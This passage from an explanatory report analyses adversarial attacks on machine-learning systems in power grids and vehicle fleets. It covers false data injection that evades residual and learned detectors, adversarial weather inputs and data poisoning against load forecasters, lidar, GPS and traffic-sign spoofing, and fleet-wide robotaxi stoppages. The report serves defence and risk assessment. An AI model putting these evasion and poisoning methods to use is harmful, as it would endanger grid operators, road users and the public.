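| 10, 12, 12 | 11.33 | 1.63 |

If the alarm threshold is 1, changing one reading sets off the alarm, but changing all three does not. In the last row, the attacker can't reach the first meter, and its correct reading conflicts with the two false ones, which sets off the alarm. However, a common response to bad data is to discard the measurement that fits worst and recalculate. Here, that would remove the correct reading and leave two false ones that agree perfectly. The protected meter only helps if the operator knows to trust it.

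An attacker who controls only one meter can also exploit the test's tolerance for ordinary errors. In this example, raising one reading from 10 to 11.2 gives a residual of about 0.98 and moves the estimate by 0.4. A lower threshold would catch this change but also raise more false alarms about slightly inaccurate meters.

In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) simulated the attack on standard test networks. The largest had 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, yet in most cases the attacker needed to control only 10 meters to put a chosen false value into one part of the estimate, because most meters respond only to conditions nearby. They also proved that an attacker who controls more than *m* − *n* meters can always carry out some attack of this kind, whichever meters they are. In the example of three meters and one unknown, this guarantee requires control of all three.

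### What the attacker has to know and control

False data injection is a white-box attack because the attacker must know *H*. That table changes whenever engineers take a line out of service or equipment fails, and normally only the control center has the current version. The attacker must also alter several meters at once, many of them inside guarded substations, or change their readings on the way to the control center. Liu and colleagues call both tasks "nontrivial" and add that experienced staff might notice that the result looks odd.

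Their mathematics also relies on the simplified equation, which becomes inaccurate on large grids. Many operators use a more exact, nonlinear version, in which readings designed for the simplified equation may leave a residual. By then, other researchers had designed an attack for the nonlinear version that aimed to falsify one power-flow measurement and needed less knowledge of the system.

An intruder who could do all this could often do damage more directly, for instance by opening the switches that connect a substation. False data would be most useful for concealment. The intruder could use it to hide an overloaded line until the line failed, or to trick operators into reducing the load on the wrong one.

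The blackout of August 2003 shows what can happen when operators have a false picture of the grid, although no attacker caused it. Alarm software had failed at an Ohio utility, and the regional coordinator's state estimator wasn't working properly, so staff didn't realise how bad the situation was. The blackout affected an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion. Consistent false data would have been harder to recognise than the missing and outdated information these operators had.

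Researchers who study evasion have trouble explaining why an attacker would make only changes that people can't see. Attackers have a better reason to be subtle on a power grid, because software checks every measurement. Zhang and colleagues note that an altered input has to obey the laws of physics and get past both the operator and the existing detectors. A simulation that lets the attacker change each measurement freely, like a pixel in an image, may therefore overstate the danger.

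### Altered weather and altered history

Outsiders can reach forecasting software more easily than substation meters because some of its data comes from other organisations. Weather data, for example, usually arrives over the internet from an outside supplier, often without strong cryptographic proof of its origin.

In *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) simulated an attack on a local grid recovering from a blackout. Operators restore power in stages, and at each stage they need to know how much power the reconnected customers will use. This is hard to predict because heaters and refrigerators that have been off for hours all start at once. The researchers used neural networks to forecast demand from the previous 72 hours of load and weather data.

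Their attack changed only the weather data in the input. It calculated which of the 288 weather values (four kinds of data for each of 72 hours) most influenced the forecast and changed a few of them. The researchers then checked whether a restoration plan based on the false forecast would work with the real demand. The test network had 123 connection points, which the plan divided into four small grids with their own power sources.

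| Small grid | Fewest altered values that made the plan fail | Share of load left without power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No failure | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 21.6 percent |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2 percent |
| 4 | 4 | 81.0 percent |

A standard attack that changed 72 values did about the same damage in grids 2 and 4, and none in grid 3. The choice of values therefore mattered more than their number. The false forecasts made the plan allocate the wrong amount of power, and the units that could adjust their output couldn't make up the difference quickly enough. The order in which the plan reconnected customers didn't change.

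The experiment behind the 81 percent figure is stronger evidence that the plan left too little room for error than that attackers pose a special danger. In the fourth grid, the plan failed when the actual load was 2,844 kilowatts and the false forecast was 2,822, a difference of 0.8 percent. Forecasts for small areas are often wrong by more than that without any attack, particularly after a blackout. Chao and colleagues assumed that the forecast would otherwise be accurate, so they didn't measure how often the same plan would fail because of ordinary forecasting errors. They recommend keeping more adjustable power in reserve during the later stages, which would help against both attacks and ordinary errors.

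They also adapted the attack for someone who can query the model but doesn't know how it works internally. The attacker raises and lowers each weather value slightly and watches how the forecast changes. Covering all 288 values once takes 576 queries. They argue this is feasible because utilities increasingly run forecasts on cloud services. But a utility has little reason to let strangers query its forecaster, so the attacker would probably need a stolen account or a similar model to practise on.

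An attacker can also poison a forecaster by changing the historical records it learns from. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) tests a forecasting method against attacks that increase a randomly chosen share of past demand figures. If an attacker raised 20 percent of the figures by 50 percent, average recorded demand would rise by 10 percent, and a simple model would tend to overestimate demand. The utility would then pay for power stations it didn't need. Underestimating demand is more dangerous, because too few stations may be ready when demand rises.

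The paper's method is designed to give less influence to figures that don't fit the rest. That should work well against large random increases, but if a patient attacker raised every figure by a few percent, none would stand out. The paper also mentions a 2018 cyberattack on a major US provider of load forecasts. Such a company is an attractive target because several utilities may rely on it.

### Learned detectors and controllers

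Since consistent false data passes the residual test, researchers have trained models to recognise it in other ways, for example from how measurements normally change over the day. The attacker then needs an error *c* that also satisfies the new detector, *D*:

*D*(*z* + *Hc*) < alarm level

This leaves the attacker fewer options, but he can search among them as he would for an adversarial example. He may sometimes succeed just by changing the readings slowly. Suppose a detector has learned that the quantity in the example with three meters never changes by more than 0.5 in a minute. It would catch a jump from 10 to 12, but an attacker who raised all three readings by 0.1 a minute would reach 12 in 20 minutes without triggering it.

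False data is more dangerous when it reaches a controller trained by reinforcement learning, because the controller can act on it without a person having to believe it first. Engineers train these controllers by letting them try actions in a simulator and rewarding them for keeping the grid within its limits. Zhang and colleagues list proposals to use them in emergencies and to manage voltage, household demand and batteries.

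If a controller tries to keep a line at 100 percent of its intended voltage and an attacker lowers the reading by 5 percentage points, the controller raises the real voltage to 105 percent while the screen shows 100. A conventional controller would make the same mistake, so this attack doesn't depend on machine learning. A learned controller adds the risk of reacting sharply to a small input change that no engineer thought to test.

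Suppose a separate protective device, with its own sensor, disconnects the line when the voltage reaches 110 percent. If the attacker lowers the controller's reading by 12 points, the controller pushes the voltage past that limit and the device disconnects the line. This protects the equipment, but customers lose power, which may have been the attacker's aim. Independent protection is more reliable at limiting physical damage than at preventing outages.

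### Attacks on demand itself

An attacker can also change how much electricity people use, without tampering with the grid's computers. Many heaters, car chargers and air conditioners connect to the internet, and someone who controlled enough of them could switch them all on at once. Every measurement would be genuine, so neither the residual test nor a learned detector would find any false data.

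Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that Europe's grid could lose synchronisation (its generators would no longer turn in step) if malware that changes power use infected more than 2.5 million devices. Continental Europe keeps about 3,000 megawatts of its fastest reserve for sudden imbalances, so 2.5 million devices would each have to add 1.2 kilowatts to use it up. A heater can add that much, but a desktop computer usually can't. The number of devices needed must depend heavily on which ones the attacker controls and how strained the grid already is.

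Hacking large customers could disrupt the grid just as much with far fewer break-ins. Ten data centers using 300 megawatts each also total 3,000 megawatts, and if they all disconnected at once, the grid would have too much power instead of too little. A hacker or a faulty software update that reached all ten could cause this.

Demand response gives attackers an indirect way to shift electricity demand. Factories in these schemes move their consumption to hours when electricity is cheap, often using a price forecast, so a false forecast could make many of them choose the same wrong hour. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026) tests two ways of altering a price forecaster's input data. An attack designed only to make the forecast wrong caused errors two to three times as large as those from a "mirror" attack, which left prices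 looking more like the original forecast.

The researchers concluded from plots of the altered data that attacks could go unnoticed up to an "attack rate" of 0.1. An automatic check might catch smaller changes than a person looking at a graph would. But a factory that buys its forecasts from a supplier may never look at the underlying data.

### Ukraine in 2015 and 2016

The first widely documented blackout caused by a cyberattack happened in Ukraine on 23 December 2015. Intruders had spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies and stolen passwords. They used the companies' remote controls to open switches at substations, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to several hours. The attackers also damaged equipment needed for remote control, so staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand.

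In December 2016, attackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, using malware that could send commands to the grid's switches automatically. The malware could use the same communication protocols as the grid equipment, which carried out the commands because it could not distinguish them from an operator's.

Neither attack required a model to make a mistake. The 2015 attackers had a password and a working control panel, so they did not need to falsify measurements.

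### Poland in December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, cyberattacks hit at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), published a month later by CERT Polska, Poland's national cyber-response team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

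At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing network equipment that didn't require multi-factor authentication. Many devices inside still had their default passwords. The attackers damaged the devices that connect the farms to the grid operator, so the operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, intruders had been active for months and had stolen information about its operations, but security software blocked their attempt to erase its computers with malware.

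Accounts differ on how close Poland came to a blackout. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to causing one for almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska reported that the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped producing. That calculation covered only the farms, so it doesn't show how losing the large heating plant would have affected the people who depended on it.

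The attackers did shut down equipment at a smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from a wind farm through a private mobile-phone network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Energy companies had treated this network as safe, but any device on it could connect to any other, and one of the plant's controllers still had its factory password. The attackers explored the plant's systems for a week, then stopped a steam turbine and the water treatment system and locked the staff out of the controllers.

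Staff restored the controllers from backups while the attackers were still in the network, and no customer lost heat or power. The repair erased the controllers' logs. Contractors had been doing maintenance, so the company assumed one of them had made a mistake and reported the outage only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks that day, and took more than three months to work out what had happened.

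If the attackers had chosen a day when nothing else happened, the case might well have been recorded as a contractor's error. A manipulated forecast would be even easier to mistake for an ordinary fault, because forecasts are often wrong. So the lack of known attacks on grid models is weak evidence that nobody has tried one.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that CERT Polska linked the attacks to Static Tundra, a group that analysts connect to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group. According to The Record, a formal attribution to the Russian service followed in July 2026. Which group was responsible makes little difference to a plant's defences, because either could have used a factory-default password.

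### Physical limits, independent meters and manual control

The simplest defence is to reject physically impossible figures, such as a wind farm producing twice its maximum output. This stops crude attacks but not the altered weather data in the restoration study, where the resulting error was less than 1 percent. Spare capacity works better against small errors because it lets the grid cope with a wrong figure even if nobody detects it, but customers pay for equipment that stands idle most of the time.

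Independent measurements make false data injection much harder, because an attacker's false data must leave the reading of any meter he can't alter unchanged. An operator can block every attack of the form *a* = *Hc* by protecting enough meters in the right places that their readings alone determine all *n* unknown quantities. One meter is enough for one unknown. The network with 300 connection points needs about 300 of its 1,122 meters protected, which is expensive but much cheaper than protecting them all. The operator should also compare the estimate from the protected meters with the estimate from all the meters, to avoid discarding readings that weren't tampered with.

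Operators in Ukraine restored power in 2015 by using manual control, which depends on staff who still know how to use it. CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose these skills. It recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and setting conditions for switching back to conventional automation or manual operation.

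The guidance has four principles: understand AI, consider whether it suits the task, establish rules and testing, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It states that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. It also recommends that operators limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, although it says problems can escalate before anyone notices them. A person can't realistically approve the actions of a controller that acts within a second, so fixed limits on what it may do are more useful.

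Some of the guidance applies directly to false data injection. Companies often gather network diagrams and years of measurements in one place to train a model. CISA warns that attackers can use such a collection to plan more precise damage. The collection could well contain what they need to reconstruct *H*. The agencies also recommend sending data out of the control network without giving the AI system a permanent way back in. This suits a model that forecasts demand or predicts equipment failures, because a person can act on its advice, but a model that controls equipment needs some way to send commands.

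All of this is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge that current international standards for AI were written mainly for office systems. The Polish sites also lacked protections unrelated to AI, so many operators should change default passwords before testing a forecaster against adversarial weather data.

### The five exposure questions

| Question | Forecasting | State estimation | Automated control | Connected devices and large loads |
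|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put inputs before the system? | Weather and data suppliers, and anyone who can alter their figures | Staff and intruders who can reach the meters or their connections | Anyone who can alter its measurements or send it commands | Owners, manufacturers and hackers |
| What does an attacker gain? | Higher costs, a shortage or a slower recovery | A hidden overload or a wrong response | Damage or a blackout | A blackout without entering the operator's network |
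| How many units fail together? | All utilities with the same supplier | Everything that relies on one control center's estimate | All sites with the same software, network or password | All devices with the same manufacturer or online service |
| How fast does an error become action? | Hours to a day | Minutes | Seconds | Seconds |
| Would anyone notice? | A large error, yes, once real demand is known | Perhaps not, if the false readings agree | An outage, yes; its cause, perhaps months later | The change in frequency, at once; its cause, later |

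Forecasters of electricity demand have an advantage over forecasters of war or crime because they learn the actual demand within a day. A utility can compare thousands of forecasts with what customers used and look for errors that are consistently too high or too low. This would help it detect an attacker who distorts the forecast slightly every day to make money, but would be much less useful against one who interferes only once, such as on the coldest night of the year.

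## Autonomous vehicle and drone fleets

A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres every second, so a driverless car has to act on its software's output before anyone can check it. Fleets of these cars now drive in cities, police forces fly drones and send robots into buildings, and armies use drones by the thousand. Most research on attacks concerns a single vehicle, such as a car that misreads a road sign. But the two largest failures described below each stopped many vehicles at once, apparently without an attacker.

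### Inside one vehicle

A robotaxi, or driverless taxi, carries several kinds of sensor. Cameras supply the colour and detail that it needs to read signs and traffic lights. Lidar measures distance with laser pulses. If a pulse comes back after time *t*, and *c* is the speed of light, the object that reflected it is at a distance of

*d* = *ct*/2

In lidar, a timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes an object's measured distance by 1.5 metres. Radar measures distance with radio waves instead of light and copes better with fog. Wheel sensors and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, track the car's own movement.

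Perception software turns the sensor data into a list of objects. Localisation software finds the car's position, usually by matching its lidar scan to a detailed stored map, because satellite positioning alone isn't precise enough to keep a car in its lane. Planning software then predicts what other road users will do and chooses a path. Drones go through similar steps, but most have fewer sensors and rely more on satellite positioning.

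A false sensor reading does harm only if it carries through every step from the sensor to the vehicle's movement. *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on vehicle sensors, follows each attack through these steps. To cause a collision by erasing an object from the lidar data, for example, an attacker has to attack continuously at close range, and the software has to rely on the lidar over the other sensors.

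### Altered signs and cars on sale

Until recently, researchers had tested altered stop signs mostly on models they had trained or downloaded themselves. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on four 2023 or 2024 model-year cars from brands popular in the American market. They rebuilt three published attacks that hide a sign from a detector, and designed the patterns on two public models because they had no access to the cars' software. They put the patterns on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, then drove towards them at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons.

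Of 30 combinations of attack, practice model, sign and car, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two, both against the same car's stop sign detector, succeeded every time. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 percent against unfamiliar models. With only three runs per combination, an attack that works 60 percent of the time would still fail every run in about 6 percent of cases. But a general weakness in commercial cars would have produced far more than two successful combinations.

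The researchers found one likely reason in the way cars remember signs. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, still had it in memory a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, whereas an attack that shows the car a false sign has to work only once. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* at each of *n* independent moments, the chances are

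hidden sign: *pⁿ*

false sign: 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If a vehicle checks for a sign at 20 independent moments as it approaches, and remembers any sign it detects, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time at each moment succeeds in only 12 percent of approaches. An attack that makes a false sign appear just 10 percent of the time at each moment succeeds in 88 percent. Real camera frames aren't independent, since a pattern that fools one frame will often fool the next. However, when Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks to account for the vehicle's memory, some that had seemed to work 50 to 90 percent of the time dropped to 6.6 percent or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

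These results fit a threat model for driver assistance better than one for robotaxis, because the cars only displayed the sign to a human driver. A robotaxi usually has stop signs in its stored map, so an attacker would have to alter the map as well. The low speed may have made the attacks look less effective than they are. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than five seconds at 25 mph, which gives it fewer chances to recognise the sign correctly. A government buyer can't use the findings to choose a car, because the researchers had agreed not to reveal which model was vulnerable.

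### False laser echoes

An attacker can also shine a laser at a lidar to make it detect surfaces that don't exist or miss real ones. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of such attacks, notes that they are harder against a moving vehicle because the false signal has to stay synchronised with the vehicle's motion.

Some newer attacks aim to mislead the car about its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) searches a route for places where map matching is easy to fool. In tests with ground vehicles, it caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, in three popular localisation programs. Conventional attacks often fail in city streets and indoors, where a scan contains many real features to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that succeeds much more often in such places. The attack in *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) needs no laser,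 because flat mirrors redirect the car's own beams so that objects appear or disappear. The paper combines controlled physical experiments with a simulator and tests the effect on Autoware, an open-source driving program.

These experiments show that published localisation and driving programs can fail badly when lidar data is false. They do not show how often a commercial robotaxi would fail in the same way, since its software may compare the lidar data with data from cameras, radar and wheel sensors.

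Nagata and colleagues also propose a defence, which compares the lidar position with the movement recorded by the inertial sensors. It detected their own attack and reduced the resulting error. A laser can't reach an inertial sensor, but the sensor's own errors grow with time. If it measures acceleration with a constant error *b*, the position error after time *t* is

½*bt*²

With an assumed *b* of 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. Such a check should catch a sudden jump of four metres. An attacker who shifts the position slowly may stay within its tolerance, just as slowly changing meter readings could evade a detector on a power grid. Wheel sensors, which drones lack, help cars limit the error that builds up over time.

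### Satellite positioning and jamming

A satellite receiver works out its position from the arrival times of radio signals. For each satellite *i*, at a known position *sᵢ*, the receiver measures

*ρᵢ* = ‖*x* − *sᵢ*‖ + *cτ*

where *x* is the receiver's position and *τ* the error of its clock. Four satellites are enough to find the four unknowns, which are three coordinates and the clock error. The signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can drown them out (jamming) or imitate them (spoofing).

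Delaying one satellite navigation signal by 100 nanoseconds adds 30 metres to the measured distance from that satellite. If a spoofer delays every signal equally, only the receiver's clock estimate changes. To change the computed position, the spoofer has to shift the signals relative to one another so that they all match another place. As with false data injection on a power grid, an error check finds no contradiction in a well-made set of false signals. In 2012, University of Texas researchers used false signals to make a small helicopter drone descend, in a test with government permission.

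Jamming takes much less skill than spoofing, and in Ukraine both armies use it constantly. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to Russian electronic warfare. Jammers block the satellite signals and the radio link that carries the pilot's video and steering commands. A jammer affects every drone within range that uses the frequencies it blocks, so all the drones in a fleet of identical models are vulnerable to the same jammer.

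Both sides have responded by connecting some drones to their pilots with a long optical fibre, which radio jammers can't block. The fibre adds weight, limits the range and can snag. Other drones carry software that follows a chosen target for the last part of the flight without a pilot. That part of the flight then depends less on radio and more on the model's accuracy, which gives the enemy more reason to use decoys, smoke and camouflage. Adversarial patterns might also become worthwhile, but they would have to work better than cheap decoys such as inflatable tanks.

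A police drone usually faces weaker opponents than a military one. If it loses its radio link, it typically flies home using satellite positioning. Someone who jams both signals could leave it hovering, drifting or landing in a crowd, so a police force that flies drones over people needs a landing plan that works without either signal.

### Why a fleet can fail all at once

An operator normally trains one driving model and copies it to every vehicle. The vehicles also share software updates, maps, a mobile network, cloud servers and remote staff. A problem with any of these can affect every vehicle. This risk, called common-mode failure, is the main difference between the safety of a fleet and that of a single vehicle.

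Two hypothetical fleets each have 1,000 vehicles. In the first, each vehicle has an independent 0.1 percent chance of breaking down on any day. In the second, a shared fault has a 0.1 percent chance each day of stopping every vehicle.

| | Separate faults | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number stopped per day | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary day | 0 to 3 stopped | None stopped |
| Chance that more than five stop on a given day | About 0.06 percent | 0.1 percent |
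| Number stopped on such a day | Usually six | 1,000 |
| Chance of losing the whole fleet at least once in a year | Practically zero | About 31 percent |

A few tow trucks could handle the separate faults on almost any day of the year, but no city keeps enough to clear 1,000 vehicles that stop at once. An operator that published only its average would look equally reliable in both cases. A city should therefore also ask for the largest number of vehicles that have ever stopped at once, and how long it took to clear them.

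### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a confirmation request to a remote worker first. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But confirmation requests spiked, the remote staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

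*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account and three figures that Waymo chose to disclose. Between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 Waymo cars operating in the affected area had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. Some news reports misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars. The cars drove on by themselves after 96 percent of the stoppages. For the rest, Waymo counted 62 retrievals by its own crews or tow trucks, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

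The stalled cars obstructed the emergency response. Firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move one, and another delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes of calls on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. It concedes that it can't fully separate the harm done by the cars from that done by the power cut.

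Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). They answer questions rather than drive the cars, and the driving software may reject their answers. Some US staff could make a stopped car creep forward at 2 mph, but Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that they had never done so outside training.

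How quickly such a team falls behind depends on how often the cars request help. For its report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies how often this happens, and none would say. Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each answer takes a minute. A fleet of 3,000 then sends 50 requests a minute, which 70 workers can handle comfortably. If 829 cars all request help at once in a blackout while the rest send requests at the usual rate, the team can handle only about 34 extra requests a minute and needs about 25 minutes to clear the queue. With 140 workers it would need about eight minutes, but on an ordinary day nearly two thirds of them would be idle.

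More staff wouldn't have solved every problem. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, and a car without a connection can't get an answer. A commentary from Stanford CIS pointed out that robotaxis blocked other robotaxis, so someone may have had to free them in the right order, which is hard if the software treats each car separately. Tow-truck drivers also lost time because Waymo doesn't give them a stuck car's exact location. Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance* quotes one who told the Washington Post that finding a car could take from 10 minutes to an hour.

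Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's explanation supports his view. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. The trouble came from hundreds of cars making requests at the same time, even though each request was sensible for the individual car.

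No attacker was involved, but anyone who can cut a city's power or mobile service may now be able to block some of its streets too, without knowing anything about cars. Waymo has since updated the whole fleet to handle unlit traffic lights more decisively and changed how it staffs large incidents. By August 2026 it was operating in 15 US cities, and its cars were still encountering situations they had no set response for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

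### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin Global (2026). In a video cited by Reuters (2026), a traffic officer said that at least 100 robotaxis had stopped. Police said that nobody was hurt and that they suspected a system failure.

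A more specific commentary, published that July by the Chinese news site Ifeng, said the cars had stopped where they were because they lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, leaving one passenger stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. Baidu hasn't confirmed this. The company had still not published the cause in September, when FintecDaily, a Chinese financial news site, reported that the service had returned to some outer districts. An accident is the most likely explanation, but outsiders can't rule out an intruder on the evidence available.

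*China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (The Straits Times) reported, citing unnamed sources, that China had stopped issuing new robotaxi permits after the incident. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that authorisations had resumed. A proposed national standard would require a car to handle a lost connection by itself instead of relying on remote staff. This would address the reported cause directly, but the car's software would have to be good enough to find somewhere safe to stop.

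### People who stop the cars on purpose

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco who opposed driverless cars immobilised Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. The cars stayed where they were until somebody removed the cone. The activists needed no knowledge of the model, and they exploited a safety feature. If a vehicle is designed to stop when its software can't determine whether it is safe to continue, anyone who can cause that uncertainty can immobilise it.

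In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, people set at least five Waymo cars on fire, and the company withdrew its service from the area. Driverless cars are easy targets because they won't drive at a person who blocks them. They also carry many cameras, and police can request the footage, so some protesters may see the cars as part of the surveillance they oppose. Better perception would not have protected these cars. The company could have protected them by keeping them off those streets, but local people would then have lost the service.

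### Who else can reach the vehicle

Vehicle manufacturers, like the suppliers of city cameras, often keep remote access to what they sell. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport company for Oslo and the surrounding area, tested two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, so in theory it could stop the bus. The onboard cameras had no internet connection. The other bus, an older model from the Dutch manufacturer VDL, could not receive software over the air, so VDL had no such access.

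Norway has about 850 Yutong buses, according to EVMagz. Ruter found no evidence of malicious activity, Carscoops reported. Electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the connection was not as well hidden as one might expect of a deliberate backdoor. Yutong said it follows local law and uses the data only for maintenance, optimisation and customer service, in a statement quoted in Novinite's *Shock Test in Norway*.

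The test therefore showed what the manufacturer could do, but not whether it intends to do it. The manufacturer's intent matters less for security than for diplomacy, because a hacker who broke into its update service might be able to do the same. Ruter's experts found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong uses, and the provider has since fixed them.

Police robots have had a similar weakness. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree, whose robot dogs some police forces had bought or tested. Someone within Bluetooth range could take control of a robot, which could then infect others nearby. The robots shared built-in encryption keys, so breaking into one showed how to break into the rest. The researchers demonstrated the flaw but did not demonstrate an attack on a police force.

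The US government has responded to such risks with rules about suppliers. In January 2025 the Commerce Department banned the import and sale of connected cars that use certain software or hardware linked to China or Russia. The ban applies to software from the 2027 model year and to hardware from the 2030 model year, and it excludes heavy vehicles, including most buses. It also addresses only the supplier's identity, although any manufacturer that updates its cars wirelessly has the same technical control over them, wherever it is based, and a criminal could steal that control.

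| Event | Kind | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cones on robotaxis, 2023 | Attack | Activists exploited the cars' caution |
| Robotaxis burned in Los Angeles, 2025 | Attack | Physical damage, no deception of software |
| Jamming in Ukraine | Attack | Armies block radio links and satellite signals |
| San Francisco stoppages, 2025 | Accident | Power cut and too many requests for help |
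| Wuhan stoppages, 2026 | Probably an accident | Police suspected a system failure; Baidu published no cause |
| Flaw in Unitree robots, 2025 | Demonstrated weakness | Researchers took control of robots |
| Remote access to Yutong buses | Suspicion | Access confirmed, no sign of misuse |

### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What it helps against | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing sensors | False lidar, signs or satellite signals | More equipment, and more stops when sensors disagree in bad weather |
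| Staged updates | Faulty or malicious software | Security fixes reach most vehicles later |
| Signed commands | Outsiders who send false commands or updates | No help against the supplier or a stolen key |
| Safe stopping without a connection | Loss of network or remote staff | More capable software in every vehicle, which activists can still exploit |
| Mixed suppliers | One fault that stops everything | Separate training, spare parts and contracts, and more frequent partial failures |

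In a staged update, the operator sends new software to a few vehicles first. If a bad update goes to 1 percent of a 1,000-vehicle fleet, it stops ten vehicles instead of all of them. But staging only finds faults that show up early and on a small scale. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in smaller power cuts, so they would probably have passed a limited trial. A backdoor that stays inactive until it receives a signal would also pass.

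A digital signature lets a vehicle check that a command came from the holder of a secret key and that nobody has changed it since. This would block commands from outsiders, but a stop command from Yutong, the manufacturer, would carry a valid signature. Ruter is adding equipment that delays signals to the bus so that it can inspect updates before they arrive. A city could also make the vehicle reject any update that lacks the city's own signature as well as the manufacturer's. The city would then need staff who could assess updates, and urgent repairs would have to wait for their approval. The Yutong bus is still easy to isolate because its critical systems have only one outside connection, so Ruter wants to act before buses become more integrated.

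Each kind of vehicle needs its own design for stopping safely. Many robotaxis pull over if they lose contact with remote staff, according to the companies that answered Markey's office, but this works only if there's room at the side of the road. If a military drone lands by itself, the enemy may capture its model. Remote staff can also make a situation worse. A Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote worker gave it wrong information, although Waymo says its software can reject bad advice. An attacker who stole a worker's login might be able to mislead a car in the same way.

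Using two suppliers makes it less likely that the whole fleet will stop at once, but makes smaller failures more common. Suppose a city splits its 1,000 vehicles equally between two companies, each with an independent 0.1 percent daily chance of a fault that stops all its vehicles. The chance of losing the whole fleet on a given day falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the chance of losing at least 500 vehicles on some day within a year rises from about 31 to about 52 percent. Using two suppliers is still worthwhile for a city that needs some vehicles to keep running in an emergency. The advantage shrinks if both companies use the same mobile network, and a city-wide power cut would affect both anyway.

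### The five exposure questions

| Question | Robotaxis and buses | Police drones and robots | Military drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can put inputs before the system? | Everyone on the street, remote staff and suppliers | Anyone nearby with a transmitter, and suppliers | The enemy, who controls the targets and much of the radio spectrum |
| What does an attacker gain? | Blocked streets, publicity or a slower emergency response | Escape, or control of a camera inside a police operation | Survival, a missed strike or a captured model |
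| How many units fail together? | All vehicles with the same software, network or remote team | All units with the same keys or software | All drones on the same frequencies or with the same model |
| How fast does an error become action? | Less than a second for driving, minutes for a traffic jam | Seconds | Seconds |
| Would anyone notice? | A stopped fleet, at once; its cause, perhaps never | A crash, yes; someone quietly watching the video, perhaps not | A lost drone, yes; whether jamming or a fault caused it, often not |

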